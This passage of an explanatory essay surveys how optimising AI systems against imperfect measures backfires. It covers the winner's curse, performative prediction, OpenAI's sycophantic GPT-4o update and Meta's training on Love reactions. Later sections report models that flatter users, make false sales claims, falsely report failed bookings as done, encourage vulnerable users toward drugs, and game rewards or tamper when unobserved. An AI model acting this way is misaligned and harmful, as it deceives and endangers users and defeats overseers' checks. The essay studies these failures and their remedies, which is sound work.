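
Here the share is one half, so the winner is really about 1.8 points better than average. A perfect test would find a version 2.5 points better. Testing each version four times and averaging the scores would raise the real share to 80 per cent and give a winner 2.2 points better, but would take 400 tests instead of 100.

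Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice, because if all the scores are equally noisy, the highest scorer is still the best bet. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret depends on which option the experimenter picks, not on the estimate. But the company needs an accurate estimate to decide whether the winner is worth the cost of switching.

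Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much test scores overstate progress when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The researchers set aside another 600 questions that were never used for selection. The final score overstated accuracy on those 600 by 13 to 20 percentage points when selection used 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the new versions were real improvements, so scores can rise steadily while accuracy improves little.

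### Why exploitation is worse than luck

Random error slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. If it were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the measured score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality eventually fell, which suggests that some outputs scored well because of faults in the measure.

Suppose one chatbot version in 1,000 scores 8 points above average on the test but is really 2 points worse than average. The table shows what happens as the company tests more versions. All figures are in points above average.

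| Versions tested | Winner's score, luck only | Winner's true quality, luck only | Winner's true quality if 1 in 1,000 fools the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.4 |

With 1,000 versions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fools the test, and if one does, it will win. Testing the winner again would expose a lucky score, but a version that fools the test would score 8 every time.

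Training makes exploitation more common because a trick earns a high reward every time, while a lucky answer usually earns one only once. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that random error is the easiest to correct of the four mechanisms it lists behind Goodhart's law, because statistical methods can adjust for it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

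A system's decisions can also change the results it later learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate when it predicts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Suppose 5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the real default rate by half a point:

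default rate = 5 + 0.5 × prediction

The bank predicts a default rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate is 7.5 per cent. It retrains its model and predicts 7.5 per cent, but the actual rate is then 8.75 per cent. With further retraining, the predictions approach 10 per cent, where the predicted and actual rates match because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. At this stable point, the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Formally, a model θ is stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ), the data that arise when the bank uses θ.

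Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if predictions affect outcomes weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of real risk instead of 0.5, the predictions would go from 5 to 11 to 18.2 and keep rising.

A stable result may still be a poor one. Suppose the bank charges 8 per cent interest when it predicts that fewer than 10 per cent of a group will default, and 15 per cent otherwise. In one group, 5 per cent would default at the lower rate and 20 per cent at the higher rate. If the bank's first model predicts 20 per cent, the bank charges the higher rate, 20 per cent default, and the model looks perfectly accurate. Retraining will never change the prediction, because the bank has no data on how these borrowers behave at the lower rate.

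If each loan is $1,000 and each default costs $500, the bank earns $2,000 on 100 loans at the higher rate. It would earn $5,100 at the lower rate, and fewer borrowers would default. Faster learning doesn't solve this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuous learning methods also converges to stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that look for stable points find the worst possible model.

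Aiming for the lowest possible error can also favour a prediction that misstates the odds. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the prediction. For example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.3 × (prediction − 0.5). The stable prediction is about 64 per cent, because predicting that makes the true chance of heads the same. Predicting 75 per cent raises the true chance to only 67.5 per cent, but the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225. The overconfident prediction does better because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. In the same way, a system rewarded for predicting what people will watch could do better by narrowing their tastes.

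### Chatbots trained on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

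OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings' contribution is unknown.

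The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It recognised the problem by Sunday, after monitoring how people used the model for two days. Quick feedback had helped to cause the problem, but it also limited the damage.

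Human ratings don't always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. People often preferred agreement when the user was right.

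When users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to study diverse values across five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Whether training on ratings makes a model flatter users therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

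*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot to win users' approval in the form of "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about 0.1 per cent of its messages. In a live A/B test, giving this goal a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. If the rate started at 0.1 per cent, the larger increase is one extra heart per about 3,600 messages.

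Both versions of Meta's chatbot scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and when training put too much emphasis on hearts, it began to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta chose this measure because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But getting users to give a heart for a cheerful goodbye may not make them more likely to return.

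A friendlier tone can also make answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by about 8 percentage points on the original questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief.

### Winning customers with false claims

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win sales, votes and attention. For sales, a model wrote competing pitches for a product, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write pitches like the winning one. The table covers a version of the training that also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. Misleading output means misrepresented products in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

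| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading output before training | Misleading output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

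Misleading output rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

The headline figures make the trade-off look larger than it was. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3 per cent gain had only a 5.7 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. That gain is how far the model's share of contests won exceeded 50 per cent, rather than an increase in products sold. The summary's largest figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the share of Qwen's posts that contained it.

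El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions. Like the simulated customers, these people preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases. But nobody in the study received a product, so nobody could discover that a description was false. A real shop would get returns and complaints, and including these in the reward might discourage false claims.

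### Targeting the most vulnerable users

An earlier experiment suggested that a model could mislead a few users while treating everyone else well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

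Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the change. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, the chatbot then stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

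Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and an AI model wrote descriptions that made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to recognise. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar targeting in newer models, but caused by hidden instructions. The instructions told 15 models to promote options they wouldn't otherwise recommend, such as a $150 airline voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen promoted them, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as a selling point. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted them in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

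These results show that many models can exploit a vulnerability a customer mentions, but because the behaviour came from instructions, they don't show that training on ratings causes it. The paper also cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. People still rated the advisers as helpful, so training on those ratings would have rewarded the manipulation.

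Information about a user can also increase flattery without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching user profile just before a question made 14 models agree inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often.

### What do the remedies cost?

A company could reward a system for the later results of its advice instead of for users' immediate reactions. *RLHS* (2025) approximates this by showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. In simulations and experiments with people, systems trained this way gave more useful advice than systems trained on immediate ratings, and users were still satisfied. But the ratings will be wrong if the simulator predicts the wrong outcome.

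Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem but takes much longer. If Cursor waited two weeks before each update to see whether code lasted, it could make 26 updates a year instead of about 1,750. Rewarding later results could also encourage the behaviour Paul Christiano worried about, where a system tampers only when nobody will find out.

Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one of them. Meta combined Love reactions with helpfulness and safety. Choosing the smaller weight on Love reactions meant giving up about two-thirds of the possible increase in them, but helpfulness fell less. A weighted total still lets a system trade one goal for another. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, an answer that loses 0.4 points of accuracy and gains 1 point of approval gets a higher total.

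A minimum standard for each measure prevents this trade. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases over problems such as unreliable behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This policy delays releases, and sometimes a tester's mistaken hunch will block a good update.

Held-out tests, which use questions or people not involved in training or selection, correct for luck. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement. A single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points, and halving that error would take roughly 256 questions. Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't reliably produce better systems, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of progress.

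New data doesn't correct a faulty measure. OpenAI tried the update on real users in an A/B test, but the test still didn't detect the flattery. The bank has a similar problem, which it can solve only by offering the lower rate to some borrowers at random. Its current model predicts a loss of $36 on each of these loans, or $18,000 for a trial of 500, when the bank would actually earn about $25,500 from the trial.

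Collecting more ratings improves the measure, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the largest true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If this pattern continued, a further improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

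A company can also search less aggressively for a high score. *Embedded Agency* describes a system that picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. If a company tests 100 chatbot versions and the scores contain only random error, picking from the top ten gives an average true quality of 1.2 points instead of 1.8, a third less. But if one version gets the top score by fooling the test, taking the top scorer gives a true quality of −2, while picking from the top ten gives about 0.9 on average.

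Judging the method as well as the result can stop tricks that take several steps. In *MONA* (2025), an overseer rates how promising each action looks, and training gives the action no credit for rewards that arrive later. This sets γ to zero in the formula for total reward and adds the overseer's rating to r₀. The system therefore gains nothing from setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the setup.

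It also can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good, such as sacrificing the queen in a chess game. The overseer can still be wrong about a single step. Using a human overseer also brings back the delay that Gwern expects companies to remove.
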